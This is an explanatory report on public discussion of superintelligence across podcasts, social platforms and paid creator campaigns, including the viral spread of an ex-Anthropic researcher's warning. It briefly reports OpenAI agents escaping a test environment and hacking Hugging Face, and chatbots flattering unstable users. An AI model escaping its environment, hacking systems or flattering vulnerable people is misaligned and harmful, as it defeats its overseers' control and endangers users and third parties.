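*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) helps explain why such camps persist. It examines what guests on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The study first appeared online in December 2025, and the figures here come from its September 2026 revision.

The researchers used several language models to break each guest's argument into a conclusion and its premises. They distinguished five kinds of premise: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and value judgements. They then used the models to compare optimistic with pessimistic arguments and look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

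Of the 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk that the models compared, 82% had contradictory conclusions, compared with 37% of pairs about jobs and 26% of pairs about human relationships. On existential risk, claims about causes made up 29% of the premises but 40% of the root disagreements, and forecasts made up 11% of the premises but 26% of the root disagreements. Present facts and value judgements were a smaller share of the root disagreements (19% and 11%) than of the premises (39% and 17%), so the guests disputed them less often than one would expect from how much they talked about them.

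One of the pairs sets Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risks are overstated, against Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. LeCun argues that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI trying to manipulate them, which will block such attacks as a spam filter blocks junk email. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and says people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies.

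Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that controlling a superintelligence forever would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a century or more. Nobody has managed that even with simpler systems. A machine that can rewrite itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, which would make any guarantee about its behaviour worthless. If a failure caused extinction, nobody would be left to fix it.

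Both men regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from a serious failure by another system, and whether the history of countermeasures is any guide to disasters that leave no survivors.

The camps on X seem to divide along similar lines. The pragmatic and high p(doom) groups both expect powerful AI soon and fear catastrophe, but disagree about whether evaluations and safeguards would still work on a superhuman system. The maximizers and the skeptics disagree about whether larger versions of today's models will lead to AGI. The democratizers fit the pattern less well because, although they make a causal claim that openness makes AI safer, they also object to concentrated power partly because of their values.

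Koçak and colleagues also expose a gap in the VET framework. Its trajectory dimension covers forecasts about speed, but no dimension covers whether people could control a very capable machine, which may be the most important question in the LeCun–Yampolskiy dispute. Morris would have to put a writer's view on control under valence, along with the writer's feelings about technology, capitalism and job losses.

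Speakers often leave values unsaid, so a transcript might hide moral disagreements. To allow for this, the language models inferred missing premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements they recorded were unspoken. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts met for months and likewise differed mostly about causes and forecasts. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation. That check covered the extraction, but the later steps, in which models decided where two arguments clashed, involved more interpretation.

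The result is encouraging in one respect, since evidence can settle a forecast in a way it can't settle a clash of values. Koçak and colleagues warn that this could change if the positions harden into political identities. But they studied people whom one host had invited to talk at length, many of them scientists and founders, and the wider public may argue quite differently.

### Bluesky and Truth Social

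In the second half of Brooks and Dupuis's analysis, Dupuis looked at how people outside AI safety circles discuss superintelligence, using Bluesky as a stand-in for the American left and Truth Social for the right. Many people joined each platform after leaving Twitter for political reasons, and Dupuis estimates that each has about two million daily users. But a platform's users are not a fair sample of a party's voters, so polls are a better guide to party differences.

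Dupuis downloaded about 500,000 Bluesky posts, and Brooks collected about 70,000 from Truth Social, both by searching for AI-related keywords. Dupuis removed posts that weren't about AI as a technology, and OpenAI's GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per platform. Dupuis grouped similar claims, picked out 30 topics that users of both platforms discussed, and had GPT-5 list where those users agreed and disagreed.

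Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype, a bubble or "slop", an insult for low-quality AI-generated material. They ridiculed concerns about AI safety, and many treated using AI as a moral failing and a sign of laziness or stupidity. Views on Truth Social were more varied. Some users also thought AI was all hype, but others were curious about AI tools, and some took superintelligence seriously and cited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in good faith. On Bluesky, Dupuis found only hostility towards them.

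Bluesky and Truth Social users both distrusted technology billionaires, used similar language about "oligarchs" and their motives, and feared that powerful people would use AI for surveillance. Bluesky users tended to name specific companies such as Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, while Truth Social users spoke of an "AI control grid". The Truth Social version may be more conspiratorial, but the worry is common. Li (2026), in *Conspiracies and Algorithms*, studied 10,087 threads from Reddit's conspiracy community and found that its members shared the general public's concerns about surveillance and unreliable information.

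Unlike most of the podcast guests' disagreements, some of these are about values. A demonstration that AI works well won't change the mind of someone who thinks using it is shameful, and might make things worse. Distrust of billionaires is also partly a judgement about their motives, so a better forecast of AI progress would do little to change it.

The study has serious weaknesses, several of which Dupuis acknowledges. GPT-5 read most of the posts and sometimes interpreted jokes or sarcasm as the opposite of what the writer meant. A Bluesky user who writes "can't wait for the superintelligence that still can't spell strawberry" could easily be counted as an enthusiast. The Truth Social data were sparse and of poor quality, and the Bluesky posts were filtered more heavily, which may have exaggerated the contrast between the two platforms.

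Brooks and Dupuis's headline figures are also in doubt. They wrote that 64% of claims on Bluesky were "very negative" about AI, against 15% on Truth Social. A reader, Jonny Spicer, pointed out that their graph seemed to show both figures for Bluesky, with 64% of claims somewhat negative and 15% very negative. If Spicer is right, Truth Social had the larger share of very negative claims. Dupuis replied that the point was worth raising, called the work "fairly low-effort and exploratory", and said the near-absence of positive posts on Bluesky was the firmer finding. The post kept the original figures after this exchange, so they are best quoted with Spicer's objection.

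The posts also date from 2025 or earlier. Truth Social's owner has since told its users that the fear of AI destroying humanity is a hoax, and no later study has checked whether they now take superintelligence less seriously.

### Reddit

Reddit is easier to study because its users sort themselves into forums called subreddits. The University of Rochester's *Who is more polarized about AI—the tech community or the general public?* (2024) describes an analysis of 33,912 comments from 388 subreddits, posted in roughly the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A team led by the computer scientist Jiebo Luo found that people in technology forums such as r/singularity held strong views both for and against AI. People in other forums were generally more positive and tended to discuss AI's social effects, including job losses. Luo suggested that personal knowledge of the subject made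 opinions stronger. The study is now mainly a record of first reactions to ChatGPT.

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, from November 2022 to June 2025. The researchers collected about 230,000 posts on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, from 39 subreddits, including r/singularity. Paid participants labelled a sample of the posts, and a language model labelled the rest. About 31% of posts expressed trust in AI, 26% expressed distrust and 41% expressed neither. Trust was slightly more common than distrust throughout the period.

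Most people based their judgement on their own use of the tools. The most common complaint was that AI was unreliable, which the models found in about 56,000 posts, compared with only about 10,000 for the belief that AI has harmful or malicious intent. Even that second category is a poor measure of concern about superintelligence, because Yudkowsky and Soares fear a machine that pursues its own goals, with or without malice. Someone may also trust ChatGPT to fix their code and still worry a great deal about its successors.

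The labelling was again unreliable for complicated attitudes. In a test, the model recognised only 15% of posts that human readers had marked as expressing both trust and distrust. The estimate that barely 1% of Reddit posts are ambivalent is therefore probably too low, especially as human readers put the share at about 3% in their own sample.

*What does Reddit actually talk about when it discusses AI*, another EA Forum post, is a smaller study that looks directly at talk about AI safety. It covers 6,374 Reddit posts from late January to 1 March 2026, which software grouped by meaning into 23 topics. The largest topic accounted for only about a tenth of the posts. The most negative posts were about losing jobs, AI-generated spam, cheating in schools, harm to creative work and broken trust in particular AI companies, not extinction. However, the posts came from searches for 40 phrases, such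 as "AI alignment" and "AI replace jobs", so the choice of phrases influenced which topics turned up.

People's occupations also affect what they discuss. *AI as a threat?* (2025) draws on posts from 72 Reddit forums for particular professions, from actuaries to firefighters, with some posts dating back to 2009. Many members feared for their jobs while using AI more at work. That combination would be hard to place on a scale from optimist to "doomer", a term some people online use for anyone who expects catastrophe.

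The forums closest to the subject have attracted less research. r/singularity is named after the moment when machine intelligence surpasses our own. According to the Latin Times, it is sceptical enough that enthusiasts founded r/accelerate as a more favourable alternative. In 2025 r/accelerate's moderators announced that they had banned more than 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, or had created or become a god. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes one moderator who blamed chatbots for flattering unstable people.

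The bans suggest that even the moderators of a forum devoted to the arrival of superintelligence distinguish between expecting it and claiming to have it already on one's own laptop. They don't show how common such delusions are, because the moderators counted only the people they removed. No systematic comparison of r/singularity and r/accelerate seems to exist.

### TikTok and YouTube

Superintelligence is a minor subject in short videos. *Memes > Doom*, published in a Substack newsletter in June 2026, covers about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year, with more than two billion views combined. The researchers found the videos by keyword, transcribed them and used language models to classify them. Videos by people who embraced AI outnumbered videos by people who opposed it by about three to one.

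The researchers call the first group "adopters" because many of its members simply use AI without arguing for it. Memes and visual effects, such as dancing pandas, made up 43% of this material, weighted by views. Careers and productivity made up another 25%. Only 1% was about scientific breakthroughs, though AI companies often talk about them.

Among the "resisters", the largest subject was the theft of creative work, at 22%, followed by deepfakes and misinformation at 19%. Job losses and general hatred of AI each made up 13%, and existential risk made up 8%. If resisters also received about a quarter of all views, existential risk would account for roughly 2% of the total. Many of the popular videos on existential risk were clips of well-known figures like Hinton, or summaries of their opinions, so the debate among experts reaches TikTok mostly second-hand. A few creators framed the risk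 in religious terms and called AI demonic.

One reader pointed out that the study classified what creators said, not how viewers reacted, so a video with two million views and comments full of complaints about slop would still count as adoption. Another doubted that AI memes should count as positive opinions, since making a funny panda video is weak evidence of what someone thinks of AI. The three-to-one ratio is therefore better evidence of what people make with AI than of how much the public likes it.

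There is even less research on YouTube audiences. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) compares keywords with the numbers of views, likes and comments that videos received, and treats "agi" and "conscious" as signs of public interest. Videos on controversial subjects such as AI art and unregulated technology drew many comments, but we can't infer from the number of comments whether people were frightened, amused or unconvinced. There appears to be no study of what viewers write under videos about superintelligence.

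### Weibo

Research on Chinese platforms covers AI ethics and employment more than superintelligence. *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China* (Mao and Shi-Kupfer, 2021) examined two platforms before ChatGPT existed and found that the conversation extended beyond officials and companies to scholars, technology workers, journalists and ordinary people.

*Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Zhang, 2025) analysed 20,037 posts about AI ethics on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to X, from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions mostly promoted compliance with official policy. Ordinary users posted satire, expressed outrage and anxiety, and complained about misinformation, plagiarism and who deserves credit for creative work. One hashtag campaign about cheating with AI drew 2.3 billion views, and Zhang thinks it contributed to national reforms on academic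 integrity.

Zhang also reports that posts raising "existential or justice-oriented concerns" received up to 7.3 times more engagement than posts in line with official policy. This category includes complaints about fairness as well as fear of extinction, so the figure doesn't show that fear of extinction itself goes viral in China. Gold V accounts, which belong to popular individuals, averaged 117.95 likes per post, against 16.09 for the Blue V accounts of organisations. The ratio of these averages is also 7.3, so the gap in engagement may have as much to do with who was posting as with what they said.

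*AI冲击何以引发职业焦虑?* ("How does the impact of AI cause career anxiety?") covers Weibo posts from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2024. Most were negative, and people worried about their own skills, the replacement of whole occupations and mass unemployment. There seems to be no study yet of how people discuss superintelligence itself on Weibo or any other mainly non-English platform.

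## How do posts about superintelligence spread?

Posts about superintelligence spread mostly through recommendation feeds and reposts with added comments, so many readers see them without searching for the subject. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, wrote a post that X displayed 169 million times within a week. Earlier posts by researchers who had left AI companies over safety seem to have drawn fewer than ten million views each. Support from Coxon's colleagues, a summer of alarming AI incidents and prompt press coverage probably all helped, but luck may have played a large part. The view count is very weak evidence about whether Coxon was right.

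### Hashtags and badges

A hashtag is a word or phrase preceded by "#" that links a post to others with the same tag. People use #AGI and #superintelligence mainly to make posts easier to find, whatever opinion the posts express. People who use #PauseAI are usually also declaring support for PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, though opponents can use the tag too.

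People also show their allegiance in their profile names. Many accelerationists add "e/acc", as the investor Marc Andreessen did, and PauseAI supporters often add a pause symbol. Followers then see these labels next to every post, including posts about other subjects.

No reliable dated counts of these hashtags seem to be available, and they would be a poor measure of the conversation. Coxon's opening post contains the word "superintelligence" but no hashtag, so a count of #superintelligence would miss it. Posts without hashtags are probably common on X, where Elon Musk asked users in December 2024 to stop using them because the system no longer needed them. A count would also miss screenshots, words spoken in videos and badges in profile names.

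Hashtag counts include a lot of irrelevant posts too. "AGI" also stands for adjusted gross income on American tax returns and is the ticker symbol of a gold-mining company. Post counts can't distinguish a hundred people from one campaigner who posted a hundred times, or supporters from people making fun of them.

### Memes and slang

The term p(doom) spreads easily because it turns a complicated opinion into a number that fits in a profile or a headline. In the week after Coxon's post, Osterhout (2026) complained in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* that much of the discussion had gone into refining estimates of the odds of extinction, which ranged from 3% to 10% to a coin toss.

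The best-known image is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction whose kind rebelled against the beings that made them. In December 2022, a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew two shoggoths to represent language models, one of them wearing a small smiley-face mask. The mask stood for the later training that uses human ratings to teach a model to be polite and helpful. The joke's serious point is that this training changes how the model behaves without making the mind underneath any less alien. Tetraspace told the *New York Times* that the monster stood for a way of thinking that people don't understand, not necessarily an evil one.

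In video games, "one-shotted" means killed with a single blow. Programmers say a model "one-shotted" a task when it succeeded on the first attempt. People also use the word for someone whose mind was taken over by a single experience, such as a drug, a book or a long conversation with a chatbot. Saying "He got one-shotted by Yudkowsky" therefore dismisses a person's fear of superintelligence without answering the argument behind it.

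This slang helps insiders recognise one another, but it probably also stops their posts from spreading further, because newcomers have to learn who the monster is to get the joke. Coxon's opening post used no slang and accused two well-known companies, by name, of "gambling with our lives", which anyone can understand.

### Reposts and recommendation feeds

When someone on X reposts with a comment, the original post appears in a box below the new text, so a scornful comment can spread the post as well as an admiring one can.

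A recommendation feed also shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. When X published much of its ranking code in 2023, it said that such posts made up about half of the average user's "For You" feed. For each post, the software estimated how likely a user was to like, repost or reply to it, among other actions. It multiplied each probability by a weight and added up the results. In April 2023 the weight was 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply.

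Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a careful explanation of superintelligence and a 0.5% chance of replying to it. With a weight of 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, the post scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. A post announcing that everyone will be dead by 2030 might have a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, for a score of about 0.43. The second post scores much higher even though fewer people like it and many of the replies may be angry. Reports and requests to see less of something counted heavily against a post, which limited this effect. X has since rebuilt the system, so the example illustrates the principle rather than exactly how Coxon's post was ranked.

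TikTok and YouTube recommend videos based more on what people watch. A user who watches a clip of Geoffrey Hinton to the end is likely to get more clips like it, without following anyone or typing a hashtag.

### What the platforms count as a view

X counts a view when a logged-in user sees a post, wherever it appears on the site and whether or not the user follows the writer. X does not check whether the user read it. The same person can add more than one view, for instance by seeing the post on a laptop and later on a phone, and writers who look at their own posts also add views.

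The two billion views in the TikTok and YouTube study of June 2026 combine views counted in different ways. TikTok counts a view as soon as a video starts to play, and is generally understood to count replays as well. YouTube doesn't publish its exact rule for ordinary videos, though marketers often cite a minimum of about 30 seconds, and it tries to remove views generated by software. For Shorts, its brief vertical videos, YouTube has counted every start and replay since 31 March 2025, even if the viewer swipes away immediately.

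Journalists often report views as if they were people. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), reported that Coxon's posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". X's counter includes repeat views, so it doesn't show how many people saw a post. The opening post's 169 million views would mean about 56 million people if each saw it three times on average, or about 113 million if the average was 1.5 times. X hasn't published the average.

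Not everyone who saw the first post read the rest of the thread. By about 10 September the third post, which contained the claim about extinction, had 24.1 million views, according to a copy of X's counter in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The first post had more than 150 million by then, at least six times as many.

The view counter can also understate a post's reach. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), reposted the third post with a comment. Zeteo's copy of that comment showed 40.2 million views, far more than the post it quoted, so X cannot have counted every display of the comment as a view of the quoted post. Coxon's total therefore leaves out some people who saw his words through Hubinger's comment, as well as those who saw him on CNN or heard about him from the singer Sheryl Crow on Instagram.

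### Coxon's post and the earlier resignations

Coxon, then 27, had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, he published a thread of seven posts. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that systems able to "hack anything" would soon exist. He argued that a private company should not decide on its own to begin the final stage of this race. He suggested that "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" might be necessary, and asked researchers at the laboratories to call for different conditions.

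The most quoted comparison comes from Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). Fortune's journalists used AI as a research tool for that article, with an editor checking the facts, so its numbers are worth checking again. Several other pieces recorded Coxon's count as it rose, including Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (2026) and paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). There is less evidence for the two earlier posts, by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026. The American Bazaar and The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* give very different totals for Sharma's post.

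| Post | Views | When counted | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, opening post | Over 115 million | 9 September 2026 | Axios |
| Coxon, opening post | Over 150 million | 10 September 2026 | Forlini |
| Coxon, opening post | 169 million | 13 September 2026, and no higher in a copy published on the 15th | paddo; Osterhout |
| Leike | 6.1 million | Not stated | Lichtenberg |
| Sharma | About 1 million | Within 48 hours | Lichtenberg; similar in The American Bazaar |
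| Sharma | Over 7 million | Not stated | The Deep Dive |

Several people read the counter behind Coxon's figure at different times, and their readings are consistent, but all of them depend on X having counted correctly. The figure for Leike has no independent support. Paddo gives 6 million, but links to Fortune's coverage and may have taken the number from there.

The figure of 1 million views for Sharma's post is an early count, so comparing it with a total that Coxon's post took several days to reach is misleading. The Deep Dive's figure of 7 million is plausible as a later count, though the same article gets the year of Leike's departure wrong. If 7 million is right, Coxon's post got about 24 times as many views as Sharma's, rather than 169 times as many. The gap was wider when the posts were the same age, because Coxon's had passed 150 million views in less than 48 hours.

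The posts by Leike, Sharma and Coxon were less similar than Lichtenberg and paddo suggest. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, and paddo describes all three as the same warning. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" at OpenAI, as quoted in Goldman and Kahn (2024), *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. In the letter reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma warns that the world is in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", announces an interest in studying poetry and closes with a poem, but doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction. Sharma had meant it as a goodbye to colleagues and was surprised that it spread. Coxon wrote that the people building AI think it could kill everyone by 2030. The difference in wording may explain part of the difference in reach,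 so comparing the three posts can't isolate the effect of any other factor.

### Why did this post spread so far?

Paddo thinks the replies made the difference. When safety researchers resigned before, their employers and senior colleagues mostly kept quiet, but this time current staff agreed in public. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here", put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed Coxon's account. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found these responses more shocking than the resignation.

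The timing partly supports this theory. Hubinger's comment appeared 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, early enough to affect most of what followed. Other endorsements came too late to start the surge. About 16 hours after the thread began, Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Drake Thomas, also of Anthropic, wrote about five hours later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." By then Coxon's post had nearly all the views it would get that week.

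The causation could also run the other way, since people are more likely to comment on a post that is already widely discussed. Support from insiders had also not been enough before. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter had much more inside support than Coxon did, but Lichtenberg does not credit it with a comparable effect on the public. Hubinger's sentence was easier to repeat because it was blunt and included a number.

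Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had already turned against the industry because of data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Several polling organisations found that opposition became a majority view in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was not a good thing to build data centres rapidly, and 77% worried about higher electricity bills. The Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict construction over the summer.

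This may have made people readier to believe bad things about AI companies. But people angry about their electricity bills don't necessarily expect a superintelligence to kill them. Dupuis found that people on Bluesky who detested AI also ridiculed those who feared it would become too powerful. The AI incidents of that summer seem more relevant. Forlini points out that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, which gave people a concrete example of AI acting out of control. The data-centre and hacking explanations both fit the order of events, and a handful of resignations can't show which mattered more.

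The press also helped from the start. According to paddo, the *Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before the thread, and three AI policy accounts reposted him with comments within 15 minutes. Paddo considers this an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early if it agrees to wait before publishing. Still, it shows that the post had organised help before Hubinger wrote anything. Some critics suspected paid promotion, but paddo saw only thin evidence for this.

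Coxon had also given up shares in Anthropic. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before they would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He kept his shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to accuse him of advertising, but it gave him no more authority. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied that he was surprised Coxon could reach so definite a conclusion "after six weeks on the job", a shorter time than Coxon gave Axios. In Osterhout's copy, that reply had 20,300 views, about one for every 8,000 views of the opening post.

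Some journalists thought the post was too vague. Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company's practices that wasn't already public. Judging by the evidence in the thread, both criticisms are fair. But the vagueness may have helped the post spread, because readers could share it without understanding any particular incident or safety procedure.

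### The political response

Politicians reacted within about two days. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called Coxon's warning "scary as hell". In Britain a former Treasury minister proposed a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning the development of "out-of-control" models.

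Lichtenberg describes the American reaction as bipartisan. Politicians from both parties were alarmed, but they disagreed about the remedy. Cruz said a pause was impossible because China would not join it, and that if there were going to be killer robots, he would rather they were American. Osterhout and Nellis (2026), who were both appalled by the remark, quote it in slightly different words in *I'd Rather We Not Build Killer Robots At All*. Sanders had been working on his bill before Coxon resigned, and the post gave him an occasion to promote it.

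The politicians' comments can't explain the first wave of views, because most came after the post had passed 100 million. They probably kept the story in the news. Other people in the industry also acted quickly. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported on 11 September that Benton and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind were moving into independent safety research. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, and Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed within hours.

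### How cascades work

Lichtenberg counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth prominent departure or collective warning since 2023. If each warning has a small chance of spreading widely, one of them probably will eventually, and people will then look for something special about it. In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download unknown songs. They divided most of the participants into eight groups, whose members could see only their own group's download counts. Different songs became hits in different groups. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly, but one middling song came first in one group and fortieth out of 48 in another. Coxon's post went out only once, so nobody knows how it would have done on another evening.

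Small early differences can grow through an information cascade, which starts when people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what they have seen others do. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each person privately receives a hint that is right two times in three. A favourable hint is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so it doubles the odds in favour of the claim, while an unfavourable hint halves them.

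Ana gets a favourable hint and reposts the claim, and then Ben does the same. Chloe can see both reposts, but her own hint is unfavourable. For her the odds are 2 × 2 × 1/2, or 2 to 1 in favour, so she sensibly reposts the claim too. David, who comes next, learns nothing from Chloe's repost, because she would have reposted the claim whichever hint she received. He and everyone after him are in the same position as she was, so a million people may end up sharing the claim on the basis of two hints.

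Those two hints can both be wrong. If people follow their own hint when the evidence is evenly balanced, a cascade begins once one side is ahead by two. The chance that two hints in a row are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, and the chance that both are right is 4/9. If the two hints disagree, the next two people start again from even odds. Wrong cascades are therefore a quarter as common as right ones, so one cascade in five is wrong, however many people join it. If thousands of people had revealed their independent hints instead, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

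Someone with much better information can break the pattern. If an expert's hints are right nine times in ten, a hint against the claim divides the odds that it is true by nine. After Ana and Ben, an expert with such a hint would put the odds at 4 to 9 and reject the claim.

It therefore matters whether Hubinger and his colleagues supplied new information or copied Coxon. Coxon claimed that people who build AI fear it could kill everyone, and that the danger is real. Hubinger was a direct witness to the fear, and each colleague who confirmed it added evidence. Their agreement that the danger is real is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because people at the same few companies read the same research and talk to one another.

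Paddo, following the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls what happened among the staff a preference cascade, in which people hide a view they already hold and each person who speaks out makes it easier for the next. This fits Coxon's claim that executives tone down their fears for the press, but it fits less well with the July letter, which many employees had already signed in public.

The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade in 1999. It builds on people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. The Hugging Face break-in gave people an example. Coxon's post then reminded millions of them of the danger, and reporters and politicians repeated the warning. Each repetition brought the danger to mind more easily and made the claim seem more plausible to some people, who then repeated it themselves.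 Kuran and Sunstein added that some people join in, or keep their doubts to themselves, to protect their reputations. Dismissing the danger as hype can become a cascade too, because a Bluesky user who took superintelligence seriously would risk ridicule.

In a cascade, people share a claim because others are sharing it, and the claim may be true or false. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make his warning more or less credible than Sharma's or Hinton's.

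People's earlier statements can help distinguish agreement from copying. The day after Coxon's thread, Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction was a reasonable estimate. He had been giving similar figures for years, so he wasn't following Coxon. Most of the 791,000 accounts that liked the opening post left no record of their earlier views, and polls taken afterwards are a better guide to what the public believed than the likes are.

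## Who organises and pays for the campaigns?

Nonprofits that fear superintelligence pay YouTube and TikTok creators to explain the danger to their followers. Groups backed by AI executives and investors have raised much larger sums, mostly for election advertising, and have also hired creators to warn about China. These groups' material rarely mentions superintelligence and often leaves out AI altogether. Both sides can buy views, but little evidence suggests that either created the public's unease about AI.

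### How a sponsored post gets made

Sponsors often hire an agency to find creators. The best records of this come from election campaigns. *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a *New York Times* investigation reprinted in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, follows one payment from Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California. The campaign hired Group Project, which hired Gutsy Media, which paid the influencer Josh Greene through Greene's own agency. The public can trace this chain only because California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors. Candidates for federal office don't have to report them.

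Fees vary widely. Steyer's campaign paid $400,000 to a creator with more than 14 million TikTok followers and $1,320 to a little-known woman registered with SideShift, one of several companies that flood platforms with near-identical posts in the hope that a few will go viral.

Some sponsors choose only the subject, while others supply sample lines or tell creators what to leave out. Kendall Boyle, a TikToker in Michigan, asked an agency who would pay for videos about the cost of living. The agency named a political nonprofit but said the nonprofit "will not be mentioned" and that "disclosure is not required".

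The Federal Trade Commission requires influencers to disclose payments for promoting products, but not for promoting politicians. Weber (2026) explains in *How to Close the Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* that the Federal Election Commission exempted influencers when it updated its online advertising rules in 2023, reasoning that they were individuals expressing themselves. Four states have their own rules, which cover only state and local races. In California, offenders face fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Fortune (2026). Most of these rules concern candidates, so they would probably not cover a paid video about superintelligence that does not endorse a candidate.

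TikTok bans paid political posts, which gives creators another reason to hide payments. One influencer and a campaign agreed to disclose a payment in the comments so that TikTok wouldn't remove the video, but the disclosure ended up in a hidden section for offensive comments. Disclosure may also reduce support for a sponsor. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) cites a survey in which 48% of respondents opposed letting campaigns pay influencers to promote candidates, even if the influencers disclosed the payment.

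### Who pays for the warnings

The videos that ControlAI, a British nonprofit, put on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, according to an April 2026 *Washington Post* report, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. But one paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science show *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million.

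However, *SciShow* had a large audience before ControlAI paid, and many of those people might have watched an episode on an unrelated subject. One would have to compare the episode with others from the same period to find out how much interest the subject itself attracted.

Hank Green did not share ControlAI's view, although it paid for his post. He said he leaned towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted viewers to hear a range of opinions, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI companies' hype and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ControlAI's own articles are blunter. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, Bilge (2026) writes that AI companies cannot control their systems and asks readers to contact their lawmakers.

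The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a media programme it launched in 2025. The programme's application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in California, requires participating creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. They can draw their own conclusions and cover job losses as well as extinction.

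Paying creators is new for this movement. Over the previous decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants meant to convince elite institutions.

### What a minute of attention costs

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*, tried to calculate what donors get for their money. They multiplied a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched, typically about a third. They then divided these viewer-minutes by the cost of making the videos, including the creators' time. For Robert Miles, one of the first YouTubers to explain AI safety, they estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes for about $1 million, or roughly 32 minutes per dollar.

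They also multiplied the minutes by three weights, for how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message and how closely that message matches what the funder wants to say. After this adjustment, good channels scored between 150 and 300 minutes per dollar. The weights can matter more than the viewing figures. Miles's audience received a weight of 12, largely because people in the field kept naming him, and that weight alone would raise 32 minutes to about 380.

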